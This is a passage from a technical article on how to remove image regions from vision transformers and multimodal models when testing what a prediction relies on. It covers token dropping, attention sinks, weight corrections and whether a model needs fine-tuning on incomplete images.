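Deleting tokens automatically limits the average to those that remain, as long as the code divides by their number and not by 196. With masking, the code has to exclude the removed tokens from the average, because they are still in the sequence at the end. Each layer adds its results to a token without erasing what was there, so a removed token still holds much of its own patch's content. With 98 of the 196 patches masked, an ordinary average would take half its terms from patches that should be absent. Covert and colleagues therefore average only the included tokens. Dummy tokens also have to be left out of the average.

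If every patch is removed, a model with a class token still returns a prediction, because that token can attend to itself. A model without one has no tokens left to average, so computing the mean divides by zero.

### Regions that do not fit the grid

Objects rarely follow patch borders, so Jain's team drops every token whose patch touches the region to be removed. The alternatives are worse for most purposes. Keeping a partly covered patch leaves some of the region visible, and blackening the covered part brings back the filler that token dropping was supposed to avoid.

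For a box that spans pixels $a$ to $b$ along one side, counting from zero, the rule removes patches $\lfloor a/P \rfloor$ to $\lfloor b/P \rfloor$, where $P$ is the patch size in pixels and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, suppose a 50×50-pixel box spans pixels 40 to 89 in both directions. With 16-pixel patches, $40/16 = 2.5$ and $89/16 \approx 5.6$, so the box touches patches 2 to 5 in each direction. Dropping this 4×4 block of patches removes 4,096 pixels instead of the box's 2,500.

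Some models have larger removable units. With 28-pixel units, the same box touches units 1 to 3 in each direction. Dropping these 3×3 units removes 7,056 pixels, nearly two thirds of them outside the box.

The number of pixels removed depends on the box's position as well as its size. If the box moved seven pixels to the right and seven down, it would touch 5×5 of the 16-pixel patches, and dropping them would remove 6,400 pixels. Dropping two objects of the same size can therefore remove different amounts of their surroundings, which makes their importance harder to compare.

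The pixel mask must first go through the same resizing and cropping as the image. The code can then divide a mask of any shape into blocks and mark each block that contains at least one masked pixel.

The rule removes every pixel of the region, but it also removes some of the surroundings. If the prediction changes, the extra pixels may be responsible. Researchers can roughly estimate their influence by dropping only the ring of surrounding patches and leaving the object in place. When comparing a ViT with a convolutional network, they can black out the enlarged region in the convolutional network's input, so that both networks lose the same pixels.

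### Architectures that need changes

Plain dropping works because each token depends only on its own patch until the first attention layer. This isn't true in vision transformers that replace the simple patch embedding with a *convolutional stem*, a series of convolutional layers whose filters overlap. Four layers of 3×3 filters, each halving the width and height of the grid, produce one token per 16×16 pixels, but each token depends on a window of 31×31 pixels. Removing a patch's token after the stem therefore leaves part of the patch's content in neighbouring tokens, much as late deletion does. One remedy is to drop every token whose window touches the region, but this removes more of the surroundings. Another is to fill the region before the stem and drop its tokens afterwards. The neighbouring tokens then contain traces of the filler instead of the object, so some missingness bias may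 return.

Dropping tokens is harder in windowed and hierarchical transformers such as Swin. Swin computes attention within local windows and merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens between stages. Both operations need a complete grid, so deleting scattered tokens breaks them.

Attention masking solves the problem inside the windows but not at the merging step, which still combines removed tokens with kept ones. It is safest to remove whole blocks that stay together through every merge. Swin merges its 4×4-pixel patches three times, so these blocks measure 32×32 pixels, and the model loses the advantage of its small patches. Masking can also leave a window with no visible tokens. With windows of 7×7 tokens, each first-stage window covers only 28×28 pixels, so a modest hole can cover it completely. The softmax then has nothing to normalize, and the code must skip the window.

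*Learned soft masks* are incompatible with deletion for a mathematical reason. In one such method, which Jain and colleagues tested, an explanation is a 14×14 grid of weights $m$ between 0 and 1. The method blends the image $x$ with a filler image $b$ according to those weights, enlarged to the size of the image:

$$x' = m\,x + (1 - m)\,b$$

The method searches for a mask that lowers the predicted class's score while hiding as little of the image as possible. It adjusts the mask's weights in small steps using the gradient, which is the rate at which the result changes with each weight. A token can only be kept or dropped, so its weight must be 0 or 1 and can't be adjusted in small steps. Jain's team therefore ran this method only on a ResNet-50, with black filler.

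Attention masking can in principle be made gradual. Adding $\ln m_j$ to every score towards token $j$ multiplies that token's term in the softmax by the weight $m_j$. A weight of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a weight of 0 adds minus infinity, which is ordinary masking. Intermediate weights have gradients, but they describe a patch that is partly absent, and there is no reason to expect the model to handle that sensibly. The final mask should still be rounded to 0 or 1 and tested again with real deletion.

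### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models take pictures as well as text. A *vision encoder*, usually a vision transformer, turns the picture into visual tokens, and a language model uses them together with the words of the question. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) drops tokens from three such models, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 Vision and LLaVA 1.6, to test whether they still report an object after its removal. The paper describes the code for Qwen2-VL and says the discussion for the other two is roughly similar.

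Qwen2-VL cuts an image into patches of 14×14 pixels, but after the encoder a small network merges each group of 2×2 patches into one visual token. Removing a single patch would leave an incomplete group. The removable unit is therefore 28×28 pixels, and the procedure becomes:

1. Resize the object's mask in the same way as the model resizes the image.
2. Mark every 28×28 unit that the mask touches, and mark all four patches in it for removal.
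3. Delete the marked patches from the list of patch embeddings before the encoder's layers.
4. Delete the same entries from the list of rotary positions.
5. Reduce the number of image placeholders in the text input to match.

Step 4 is necessary because Qwen2-VL's encoder uses *rotary positional embeddings*. It rotates the queries and keys inside the attention layers by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, instead of adding a position vector to each token at the start. The model stores these angles separately from the tokens, so applying the same selection to both keeps each patch paired with its original position.

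The placeholders in step 5 mark where the visual tokens go among the words. A 448×448 image has 1,024 patches and needs 256 placeholders. If an object touches 3×3 units, dropping it removes 36 patches, leaving 988 patches, which need 247 placeholders. If the text input still had 256, nine of them would have no matching visual token.

Hosseini and colleagues checked their code on a photograph of a howler monkey by asking Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with the image. When they blacked out the monkey, the model described an animal's silhouette floating in the air and suggested that the picture had been altered. When they dropped the monkey's tokens instead, the model described branches and leaves and reported nothing wrong. Replacing the pixels in the dropped area with random noise did not change the answer, so they concluded that the model receives no information from dropped regions.

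The check can't show that the monkey is gone, because the model gave the same answer for the original photograph, with the monkey in full view. The noise is a better test, but the team doesn't report the model's answer for the noisy image without dropping, which would show whether the model's answers mention visible noise. Comparing the model's raw output scores with and without the noise would settle the question.

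Newer models in the same family also accept incomplete sets of patches. Wang and colleagues explain that Qwen3-VL uses positional encodings rather than sequence order to determine spatial layout throughout the pipeline. A subset of patches is therefore a valid input if each patch keeps its original coordinates. This also applies in the language model, which gives every visual token a height and a width coordinate. Renumbering the remaining tokens there would lose their original positions, even if the encoder had preserved them. Qwen3-VL has 16×16 patches and the same 2×2 merging, so its smallest removable unit is 32×32 pixels.

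Qwen3.5's language model alternates ordinary attention with *linear attention*, a variant that needs less computation. The linear attention layers receive no explicit coordinates, so they rely on sequence order. Setting attention scores to minus infinity works only where there is a softmax, so deleting tokens before the encoder is simpler for Qwen3.5. Wang and colleagues found that deleting duplicate blocks lowered its average score on seven document benchmarks by at most 0.8 percentage points at each of three model sizes.

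A model can accept a subset of patches but still handle it badly. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's average score on the same document benchmarks fell only from 69.2% to 68.3%. On ScreenSpot V2, which tests how well a model locates elements such as buttons in screenshots, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 81.4%. Lost content can hardly explain the drop, because every deleted block was an exact copy of a neighbouring one, although the size of a blank panel may help to locate a button. After the team trained the model to reproduce its own full-image outputs from the reduced images, accuracy returned to 90.6%.

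## What dropping tokens does to attention

A layer's attention weights sum to one, however few tokens remain. Dropping a patch therefore shifts its share of the attention to the remaining tokens, which changes the weight the model gives to each of them. The softmax does this *renormalization* automatically.

### The shift in a layer's output

Consider one token in the first layer and its attention weights $a_j$ towards all the tokens of the full image. As before, $K$ is the set of kept tokens and $R$ the set of removed ones. The kept tokens hold a share of the attention

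$$M = \sum_{j \in K} a_j$$

and the removed tokens hold the other $1 - M$. Deleting the tokens in $R$ leaves the numerator of each kept weight unchanged and shrinks the denominator to $M$ times its old size. Each kept weight therefore grows by a factor of $1/M$:

$$a'_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{l \in K} \exp(s_l)} = \frac{a_j}{M}$$

Now let $\mu_K$ and $\mu_R$ be the weighted mean values of the two groups:

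$$\mu_K = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in K} a_j v_j, \qquad \mu_R = \frac{1}{1-M}\sum_{j \in R} a_j v_j$$

The output on the full image is $M\mu_K + (1-M)\mu_R$, and after deletion it is simply $\mu_K$. The output has shifted by

$$\mu_K - \big(M\mu_K + (1-M)\mu_R\big) = (1-M)(\mu_K - \mu_R)$$

If the code instead sets the removed weights to zero after the softmax and does not rescale the others, the output is $M\mu_K$ and the shift is $-(1-M)\mu_R$. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, derive both formulas with the signs reversed. Confusingly, they call zeroing without rescaling "deletion".

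For example, take four tokens with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and values 1, 2, 1 and $v$, and remove the last one. The kept tokens hold $M = 0.6$ of the attention and contribute 0.8 to the output, so $\mu_K = 0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$.

| Value $v$ of the removed token | Full output | Token deleted | Weight zeroed after the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
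| 0 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.8 |

With $v = 5$, the removed token contributed most of the output, and deleting it lowers the output by more than half. A test of reliance is meant to detect this kind of change. With $v = 1.33$, the token's value matched the average of the others, so deleting it leaves the output unchanged even though it held 40% of the attention. With $v = 0$, the token added nothing to the sum, yet deleting it raises the output by two thirds.

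Zeroing leaves the output unchanged when $v = 0$, but this doesn't make it the better method, because where zero lies depends partly on how the network is parameterized. Suppose we add the same vector to every value in a layer and subtract its effect from the constant that the layer adds afterwards. Since the attention weights sum to one, the original and altered networks make exactly the same predictions on every image, even when the same tokens are deleted from both. Zeroing gives the two networks different outputs, because the weights no longer sum to one and the added vector no longer cancels.

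Mudarisov and colleagues compared the two methods on language models. Within each *attention head*, one of the parallel attention computations in a layer, they kept only the $N$ highest weights for each token. They looked for the smallest $N$ that raised the model's average loss by no more than 5%. Gemma-7B needed 226 tokens without rescaling and only 7 with it. Rescaling reduced the number from 33 to 15 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 14 to 8 for Mistral-7B. But rescaling does not always help. When the team allowed a 10% increase in loss and ranked tokens by weight times the size of their value, Mistral-7B needed 9 tokens without rescaling and 11 with it. This can happen because rescaling brings the output closer to the original only if $\mu_R$ is closer to $\mu_K$ than to zero.

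These figures measure how well each method preserves a language model's original behaviour. The tokens were also selected separately for each head, whereas token dropping removes the same patches throughout the model. Covert and colleagues compared removal mechanisms on image classifiers, but they looked at the classifiers' predictions rather than their attention weights.

### Attention sinks

The case with $v = 0$ matters because trained transformers often give a lot of attention to tokens that contribute little, called *attention sinks*. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it, and putting a large weight on a token with a small value keeps the head's output small. Dropping the sink shifts its weight to the other tokens, which then contribute more to the output.

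In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured where attention goes when sink tokens are removed from multimodal language models, in which visual and text tokens share one softmax. In one example, the visual sink tokens held 0.0534 of the attention. After the team removed them, attention on the sink tokens in the system prompt (the fixed text instructions at the start of the input) rose by 0.0505, so almost 95% of the freed attention went to other sinks. Renormalization alone would produce this result if the text sinks already held about 90% of the attention, because it increases each remaining token's attention in proportion to what that token already had.

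An image classifier has no system prompt, so this measurement does not transfer to it. If a classifier has a strong sink outside the removed region, such as its class token, that token may absorb much of the freed attention in the same way. If the strongest sink was inside the region, the freed attention goes to ordinary patches instead.

Fan's team also tested whether the model depended on the content of the visual tokens or only on having somewhere to direct attention. In the first two layers of LLaVA-v1.5 7B, they stopped the text tokens from attending to any of the 576 visual tokens. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 62.0% to 57.4%. When they instead moved all of that attention onto a single visual token, accuracy was back at 62.0%, and it stayed within half a point of that whichever token they chose. Almost all of the damage in these layers therefore came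 from removing the places attention could go, rather than from losing the content of 575 patches.

The same team ranks tokens by setting one token's weight to zero, leaving the other weights unchanged, and measuring how much the output changes. This method can rank a sink too low, because the change is $-a_j v_j$ and a sink's value $v_j$ is small. Deleting the token would change the output by $a_j(\mu_K - v_j)$, where $\mu_K$ is the weighted mean value of all the other tokens, and this change can be large.

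### Background patches that work as registers

Vision transformers can develop something similar in their patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In its largest model, most patch tokens had a *norm* (vector length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens formed around layer 15 of 40, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, typically in plain background.

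The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches. A simple classifier could identify a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. However, the high-norm tokens held much more information about the whole image. A classifier identified the aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from one high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from one normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model detects patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store and process global information.

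High-norm tokens also tend to attract a large fraction of the attention, according to *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026). A patch of empty sky may therefore matter to the computation for reasons unrelated to the sky. If a researcher drops the patch and the prediction changes, that doesn't necessarily mean the model relies on the sky.

Token dropping happens before the first layer, when no token has yet stored information about the rest of the image, so none of that information is lost. But the model can no longer use the dropped token for storage in later layers. It might use another plain patch instead, if enough are left.

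*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) provides evidence that part of what these tokens supply is the same for every image. In CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer trained on images and their captions, a few of the numbers inside the tokens are enormous. Setting the two largest to zero significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their average values hardly affected it. The averages contain no information about the particular image, so the loss of such information does not explain the drop in accuracy. This is compatible with Darcet's finding that high-norm tokens store information about the image, because two numbers are a tiny part of each token.

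Painting over such patches, by contrast, seems to do little harm. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports masking patches in the input image, starting with those whose features correlated most strongly with the class token. Most of these were background. Masking up to 70% of the patches in this order did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, and sometimes raised it slightly. But masked patches still produce tokens, which can still serve as sinks, so the experiment shows only that the model can do without the content of these patches, and not that it can do without their tokens. Keeping those tokens may be a rare advantage of filler pixels over token dropping.

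Not every model has this problem. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in the original DINO or in the three smallest of six DINOv2 sizes. They did find them in the base and large sizes of both OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, the latter of which is trained on labelled images.

Their remedy was to train models with *registers*, extra tokens that belong to no patch. A single register was enough to make the high-norm patch tokens disappear, although the team used four. When dropping patches from such a model, the code should keep every register along with the class token. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that DINOv2 with four registers could lose the function of roughly one before signals resembling the old high-norm tokens reappeared in its attention maps.

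### Fifty tokens instead of 197

If a test removes 147 of an image's 196 patches, 49 patches and the class token remain. If all the attention scores are equal, each weight rises from 1/197 to 1/50, almost fourfold. If one remaining token's scaled score is 4 higher than all the others, its weight rises from 22% to 53%, although none of the scores has changed. Attention in a sparse image is therefore more concentrated than it ever was during training, unless the model was trained on incomplete images.

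An average over fewer tokens also varies more. If the values were independent and the weights equal, the standard deviation of the output would roughly double when the number of tokens fell from 197 to 50. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so this is only a rough guide.

Which patches are dropped can matter more than how many. Randomly chosen patches are a fair sample of the image, so $\mu_K$ and $\mu_R$ tend to be similar and the shift $(1-M)(\mu_K - \mu_R)$ can be small even when $M$ is low. But an object's patches usually have distinctive values, so removing them can shift the output considerably even if there are few of them.

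The formula is exact only in the first layer, where the kept tokens still have the same queries, keys and values as in the full image. That layer adds its shifted output to every token, so the second layer computes different scores and a different $M$. Later layers can amplify the difference or partly cancel it. Some of the accumulated difference is what the experimenter wants, because the kept tokens would have absorbed content from the removed ones in the full image. The rest comes from the rescaled weights. Both effects end up in the same vectors, so the experimenter can't separate them using the model's prediction alone.

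The damage also varies by layer. Mudarisov and colleagues restricted one layer of Gemma-7B at a time to its 128 highest attention weights per token, without rescaling. Restricting the first layer raised the loss by 70.9%, and restricting a single head in that layer raised it by 62.1%. In Qwen and Mistral, the largest single-layer effects were 1.86% and 0.33%, even though the team kept far fewer tokens. The effects of restricting layers separately also do not add up to the effect of restricting them all at once.

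A researcher can look for warning signs by running the model on the intact image and adding up the attention to the patches due for removal, which gives $1 - M$ for every head and layer. If a few patches of plain background receive a large share of the attention, they are probably sinks, and a change in the prediction after dropping them needs cautious interpretation. These values are only approximate after the first layer, for the reason just given.

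### Tests on image classifiers

Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, tested how image classifiers respond to losing most of their tokens. They used eight pretrained vision transformers and all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, mostly with 441 patches per image. In each trial, they kept about 40 patches, in square blocks at random positions, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. They ran 1,000 trials per image and removed the tokens at four depths. Removing them before the first block of layers is token dropping in the usual sense.

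The table compares DINOv3, which has a class token and four registers, with SigLIP 2, which has neither. For these DINOv3 figures, the classifier used only the average of the patch tokens.

| Predictions unchanged (%) | Removal at the start | After 3 blocks | After 6 blocks | After 9 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
| DINOv3, class token and registers also removed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 36.0 |
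| SigLIP 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 38.8 |
| SigLIP 2, five highest-norm tokens kept | 2.7 | 10.6 | 36.6 | 66.0 |
| SigLIP 2, five random tokens kept | 0.9 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 43.5 |

In the first DINOv3 column, removing the class token and registers at the start of the network reduced the share of unchanged predictions from 43.9% to 0.2%. Lost image content can't explain this drop, because at that point these tokens contain only learned values that are the same for every image, and the classifier did not read the class token in this test. Disturbed attention is the most likely cause, although these tokens may have functions other than absorbing attention.

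SigLIP 2, which has no special tokens to begin with, does almost as badly. Its accuracy on intact images is close to DINOv3's, and the surviving patches contain enough information for DINOv3 to keep nearly half of its predictions. Training on captioned images does not seem to be responsible either, since TIPSv2, which was also trained on image–text pairs but has a class token, kept 34.5% of its predictions when tokens were removed at the start.

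Wyatt and colleagues found that SigLIP 2's high-norm tokens form on patches from about the sixth block onwards. Keeping the five highest-norm tokens at that point raised the share of unchanged predictions from 8.7% to 36.6%, while keeping five random ones raised it only to 11.7%. Keeping the highest-norm tokens hardly helps at the start, when no patch token yet contains information about the rest of the image. When the team removed tokens after three blocks, a new high-norm token formed among the remaining ones in only 12–16% of trials, so one cannot count on another patch to take over the role.

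The damage also affects explanations. The team scored each patch by how much its presence raised the probability of the predicted class, then measured how much of the positive score fell outside the box around the object, on a scale where 1 means that the scores don't reflect the object at all. With removal at the start, SigLIP 2 scored 0.94, and the other models scored between 0.31 and 0.36. SigLIP 2's highest-scoring patches tended to lie in the corners of the image. Anyone who took these scores as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the object.

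These conditions are extreme: keeping 40 of 441 patches removes 91% of the image, so much of the fall in DINOv3's figures must be due to lost content. The team also tested keeping a quarter of the tokens, the same fraction as 49 of 196 patches. When they kept the quarter that most supported the prediction, DINOv3 gave its original answer for about 98% of images. This choice of tokens favours that answer, but the result shows that removing most of the tokens need not disrupt the model.

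SigLIP 2 was the only one of the eight models with neither a class token nor registers, so the comparison between models with and without them depends on a single case. The study measured predictions, not attention weights, so it supports the sink explanation but does not trace where the freed attention goes in a classifier. Fan's team did trace this in a language model.

### Correcting the weights

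If renormalization disturbs the model, an obvious response is to adjust the scores of the remaining tokens. *CAR* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts them in multimodal language models that discard visual tokens to save computation. Discarding about 90% of the visual tokens, even at random, reduced the text's attention to the image in the middle layers to 51–64% of its original level. The lost attention went to the text tokens, which all remained.

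The correction adds a constant to the score of every retained visual token. If $k$ of $N$ visual tokens remain, the constant is

$$b = \ln \frac{N}{k}$$

which multiplies each token's term in the softmax by $N/k$. This improved the accuracy of existing methods at locating objects in an image by up to 24 percentage points.

In an image classifier, the constant would apply to the attention scores of the patch tokens but not to those of the class token or registers. Adding it to every score would have no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. With 49 of 196 patches left, the constant is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

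*Proportional attention* is a related correction from token merging, a technique that combines similar tokens into one. It adds $\ln s$ to the attention score of a token that represents $s$ patches. If the $s$ original tokens were identical, this gives the same output as keeping them all, because $s\exp(z) = \exp(z + \ln s)$. Jiang's team uses a similar version for answering questions about images. They assign each discarded token to the most similar retained one, then add a larger constant to the scores of retained tokens that represent more discarded ones, up to a limit of $\ln(N/k)$.

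All these corrections are designed to reproduce the full model's output. That makes sense for saving computation, where any change in the answer is an error, but not for testing reliance, where that change is what the researcher wants to measure. Proportional attention is particularly unsuitable because it treats the missing patches as copies of similar visible ones. If a photograph shows two dogs and a researcher removes one, the correction may give the other dog's patches the weight of both. This would again fill in the removed content, through attention weights instead of pixels.

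The uniform constant is easier to defend because it leaves the proportions among the visible patches unchanged and adjusts only the balance between patches and the class token or registers. But it rests on the assumption that the removed patches received an average amount of attention. Suppose the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.7 to the 98 patches of an object and 0.1 to the 98 patches of background. Dropping the background changes the patches' total share from 0.80 to $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$. Adding the constant, here $\ln 2$, to the patch scores raises the share to $1.4/1.6 = 0.875$, which is further from the original 0.80 than the uncorrected 0.78.

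There is also no reason a model should attend as much to a quarter of an image as to the whole image. When testing whether a model relies on an object, it is safer to report the uncorrected result and use the uniform constant as a check. If the prediction changes after ordinary dropping but not when the constant is added, the change may be due more to the balance of attention than to the missing object.

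## Whether the model has been trained on incomplete images

A standard vision transformer is trained on complete images, so an image with half its tokens missing differs from its training inputs. Token dropping avoids filler that could distort the prediction, but it doesn't remove this mismatch. Researchers disagree about how much the mismatch matters. Covert and colleagues found that fine-tuning on partial images becomes necessary as more patches go missing, whereas Jain and colleagues concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining. Comparing the two results first requires a definition of the right prediction for a partial image.

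### The right prediction for a partial image

Let $s$ be the set of visible patches, $x_s$ their content, and $f(x)$ the vector of class probabilities that the original model gives for the full image $x$. Covert's team takes the correct prediction to be

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_s]$$

The correct prediction for a partial image is the average of the model's predictions over all full images that share its visible patches, weighted by how likely each image is. Suppose the visible patches show a lawn, and only two things, equally likely, could fill the hole. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.3 with the other, the correct probability for the partial image is 0.6.

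With every patch visible, only one full image is possible, so the average is the model's ordinary prediction. With no patch visible, the average covers the whole dataset, and for an accurate model and ten equally common classes it gives each class about 10%. There is no particular reason to expect such even probabilities from an untuned network that receives only its class token.

If the classifier is perfect, meaning that $f(x)$ equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each class $y$, the target equals $p(y \mid x_s)$, the best possible prediction from the visible patches. If the classifier is imperfect, its mistakes are also averaged into the target. This suits debugging, where the mistakes are part of what the researcher wants to study.

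A network can learn to approximate this average, but nobody can compute it directly, because a real dataset almost never contains two photographs with identical visible patches.

### Fine-tuning towards the target

Covert's team copies the classifier, hides random patches from the copy by attention masking, and trains the copy to reproduce the original's prediction for the full image. The tuned copy is called a *surrogate*. If $g(x_s)$ is its prediction, the training minimizes

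$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x) \,\|\, g(x_s)\big)\big]$$

This is the KL divergence from earlier, but it compares two sets of class probabilities for a single image instead of the class totals for a dataset. The procedure needs no labels because it uses the original model's outputs instead.

The proof that this loss leads to the target is short. Consider all the full images that share one set of visible patches. The surrogate receives the same input for each of them, so it has to give them all the same answer. Write $\bar f$ for the target $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_s]$. The logarithm inside the divergence splits into two parts:

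$$\ln\frac{f_y(x)}{g_y} = \ln\frac{f_y(x)}{\bar f_y} + \ln\frac{\bar f_y}{g_y}$$

Multiplying by $f_y(x)$, adding up the classes and averaging over the images gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x) \,\|\, g) \mid x_s\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x) \,\|\, \bar f) \mid x_s\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, g)$$

The surrogate does not affect the first term on the right, which reflects how much the hidden patches matter to the original model. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $g = \bar f$. The loss is therefore lowest when the surrogate gives the target prediction.

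In the lawn example, a surrogate that outputs 0.6 for "dog" has an average loss of 0.205 nats. One that outputs 0.9, as if the contents of the hole were known, has an average loss of 0.516 nats. The difference of 0.311 is the divergence between the target and the overconfident output. Swapping $f$ and $g$ in the divergence would change the best output from the plain average to a normalized geometric mean, about 0.66 here.

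The proof holds only at a perfect optimum and only for sets of patches that can occur in training. Covert's team first draws the number of visible patches, with every number from 0 to 196 equally likely, and then picks that many patches at random, so the surrogate is trained on many very sparse images. Tossing a coin for each patch would have been simpler but would almost always leave between 77 and 119 patches visible.

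This scheme can produce any set of patches, but it will almost never produce a hole in the shape of a dog, because randomly chosen patches are scattered across the image. How well the surrogate handles whole missing objects therefore depends on how well it generalizes from scattered holes.

### Removal methods with and without fine-tuning

Covert's team compared several ways of removing random patches from the input of ViT-Base classifiers on three datasets. ImageNette contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, MURA contains X-rays of bones and joints that doctors have labelled normal or abnormal, and Oxford-IIIT Pets contains 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The team tested five methods on the original classifiers:

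- attention masking, which gives the same predictions as token dropping
- setting the attention weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others
- setting the pixels of the removed patches to zero
- setting their token embeddings to zero
- replacing them with random patches from the dataset.

They also fine-tuned two surrogates for each dataset, one with attention masking and one with zeroed pixels. For every method, they measured the KL divergence from the original model's full-image predictions at different removal rates.

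Most of the methods stayed close to the full-image predictions when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Missing patches had especially little effect on ImageNette, which the team attributes to its large objects. As more patches were removed, the methods without fine-tuning diverged from the full-image predictions. The two surrogates did best at every removal rate on all three datasets, with little difference between them. Accuracy against the true labels showed a similar pattern.

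The heights of the KL curves are hard to interpret, because even a perfect surrogate can't predict what the hidden patches would have changed. The gaps between the curves are more useful. Every method has the same unavoidable loss, the first term in the equation above, so subtracting one curve from another cancels it and leaves the difference in how far the two methods are from the target. The comparison still favours the surrogates, because it scores them on the quantity they were trained to minimize and removes patches at random, as their training did.

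The two surrogates performed equally well, which suggests that training on incomplete images matters more than how patches are removed. Once a network has trained on images with zeroed patches, a zeroed patch signals missing content. Token dropping has an advantage on networks without this training, and it also avoids confusing a missing patch with a real patch of the same colour.

The same team's tests of explanations give some idea of how well the surrogates with attention masking classify incomplete images. The team removed patches in random order and averaged the surrogate's probability for the true class over the whole range from the full image to the empty one. The average was 0.951 for ImageNette, 0.845 for Pets and 0.847 for the abnormal X-rays in MURA. Since an empty ImageNette image should get only about 0.1, the probability must stay close to 1 until few patches are left. Larger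 networks did somewhat better on ImageNette, from 0.907 for ViT-Tiny to 0.956 for ViT-Large, though they may also be more confident on full images.

### Remove and retrain

Researchers were retraining convolutional networks on damaged images before anyone dropped tokens to reduce missingness bias. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested whether methods that rank pixels by importance find the pixels that matter. The usual test removes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues objected that accuracy might fall because the damaged images look unlike the training data.

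Their alternative is called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. Replace a chosen fraction of the top-ranked pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, and compare it with the result for a random ranking.

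A ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet images, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when Hooker's team replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contain most of the information the task requires, and lost content can explain only a small part of the original network's drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues argue that the filler that replaces pixels is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

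ROAR takes a lot of compute. The team tested 18 ranking methods at five removal levels and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 450 training runs per dataset. ROAR can also mislead, because the ranking determines which pixels are removed. The holes therefore differ systematically from class to class, and the new network can learn to recognize their shapes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to the blurriness of the importance maps.

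Jain's team borrowed the idea of retraining but removed patches at random, so the holes gave no clue to the class. They trained a new ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out and a new ViT-S with half of the tokens dropped, keeping all other settings the same. Then they removed patches from test images and counted how often each network kept its prediction. The retrained ResNet kept far more of its predictions than the standard one, while the retrained ViT behaved much like the standard ViT. Jain and colleagues concluded that retraining is important for convolutional networks but unnecessary for vision transformers with dropped tokens, which avoid the bias "for free".

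### Whether the two results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two teams measured. Jain's team counted changes of label, but a label can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 on the full image and 0.60 on the partial one, and gives "cat" the rest, the label doesn't change but the KL divergence is 0.46 nats. However, Covert's team also found that accuracy fell faster without fine-tuning. Accuracy depends only on labels, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement.

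Another difference is that Jain's team compared each network with its own predictions for full images, while Covert's team compared every method with the same original model. Jain's result shows that the standard ViT-S is about as consistent with itself as the retrained one, but two equally consistent networks can both be far from the target.

Jain's ViT-S was retrained on images with half of their patches missing, whereas Covert's surrogates were trained on images with every removal rate. When 90% of the patches are missing, about 20 remain, far fewer than the 98 in the images used to retrain Jain's network. That network is therefore a weak baseline at high removal rates, where Covert's team found the largest benefit from tuning.

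Finally, the images were different. ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, which a network can recognize from many subsets of patches, but an abnormality in an X-ray may occupy only a few patches. When part of an X-ray is missing, the network should often become less certain, and training on complete X-rays alone doesn't teach it to do this.

The measurements can therefore both be right, but the general conclusion that vision transformers need no retraining goes beyond Jain's evidence. That evidence supports only the narrower claim that training an ImageNet ViT-S with half of the tokens missing doesn't noticeably help it keep its labels. Later results also count against the general conclusion. In the tests by Wyatt and colleagues described above, SigLIP 2 lost nearly all of its predictions when only 40 of 441 patches remained. In the screenshot test by Wang and colleagues, training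 on reduced images restored the accuracy that Qwen3-VL had lost.

An untuned ViT is probably good enough for checking whether a label changes when a photograph loses less than a quarter of its patches. Fine-tuning matters much more for methods that work with probabilities or other scores and remove large parts of the image, as many explanation methods do. A researcher who is unsure can fine-tune one surrogate and compare it with the original model at the removal rates the study will use. If the two give similar probabilities, the original is safe to use alone.

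### Encoders that learn from a quarter of the image

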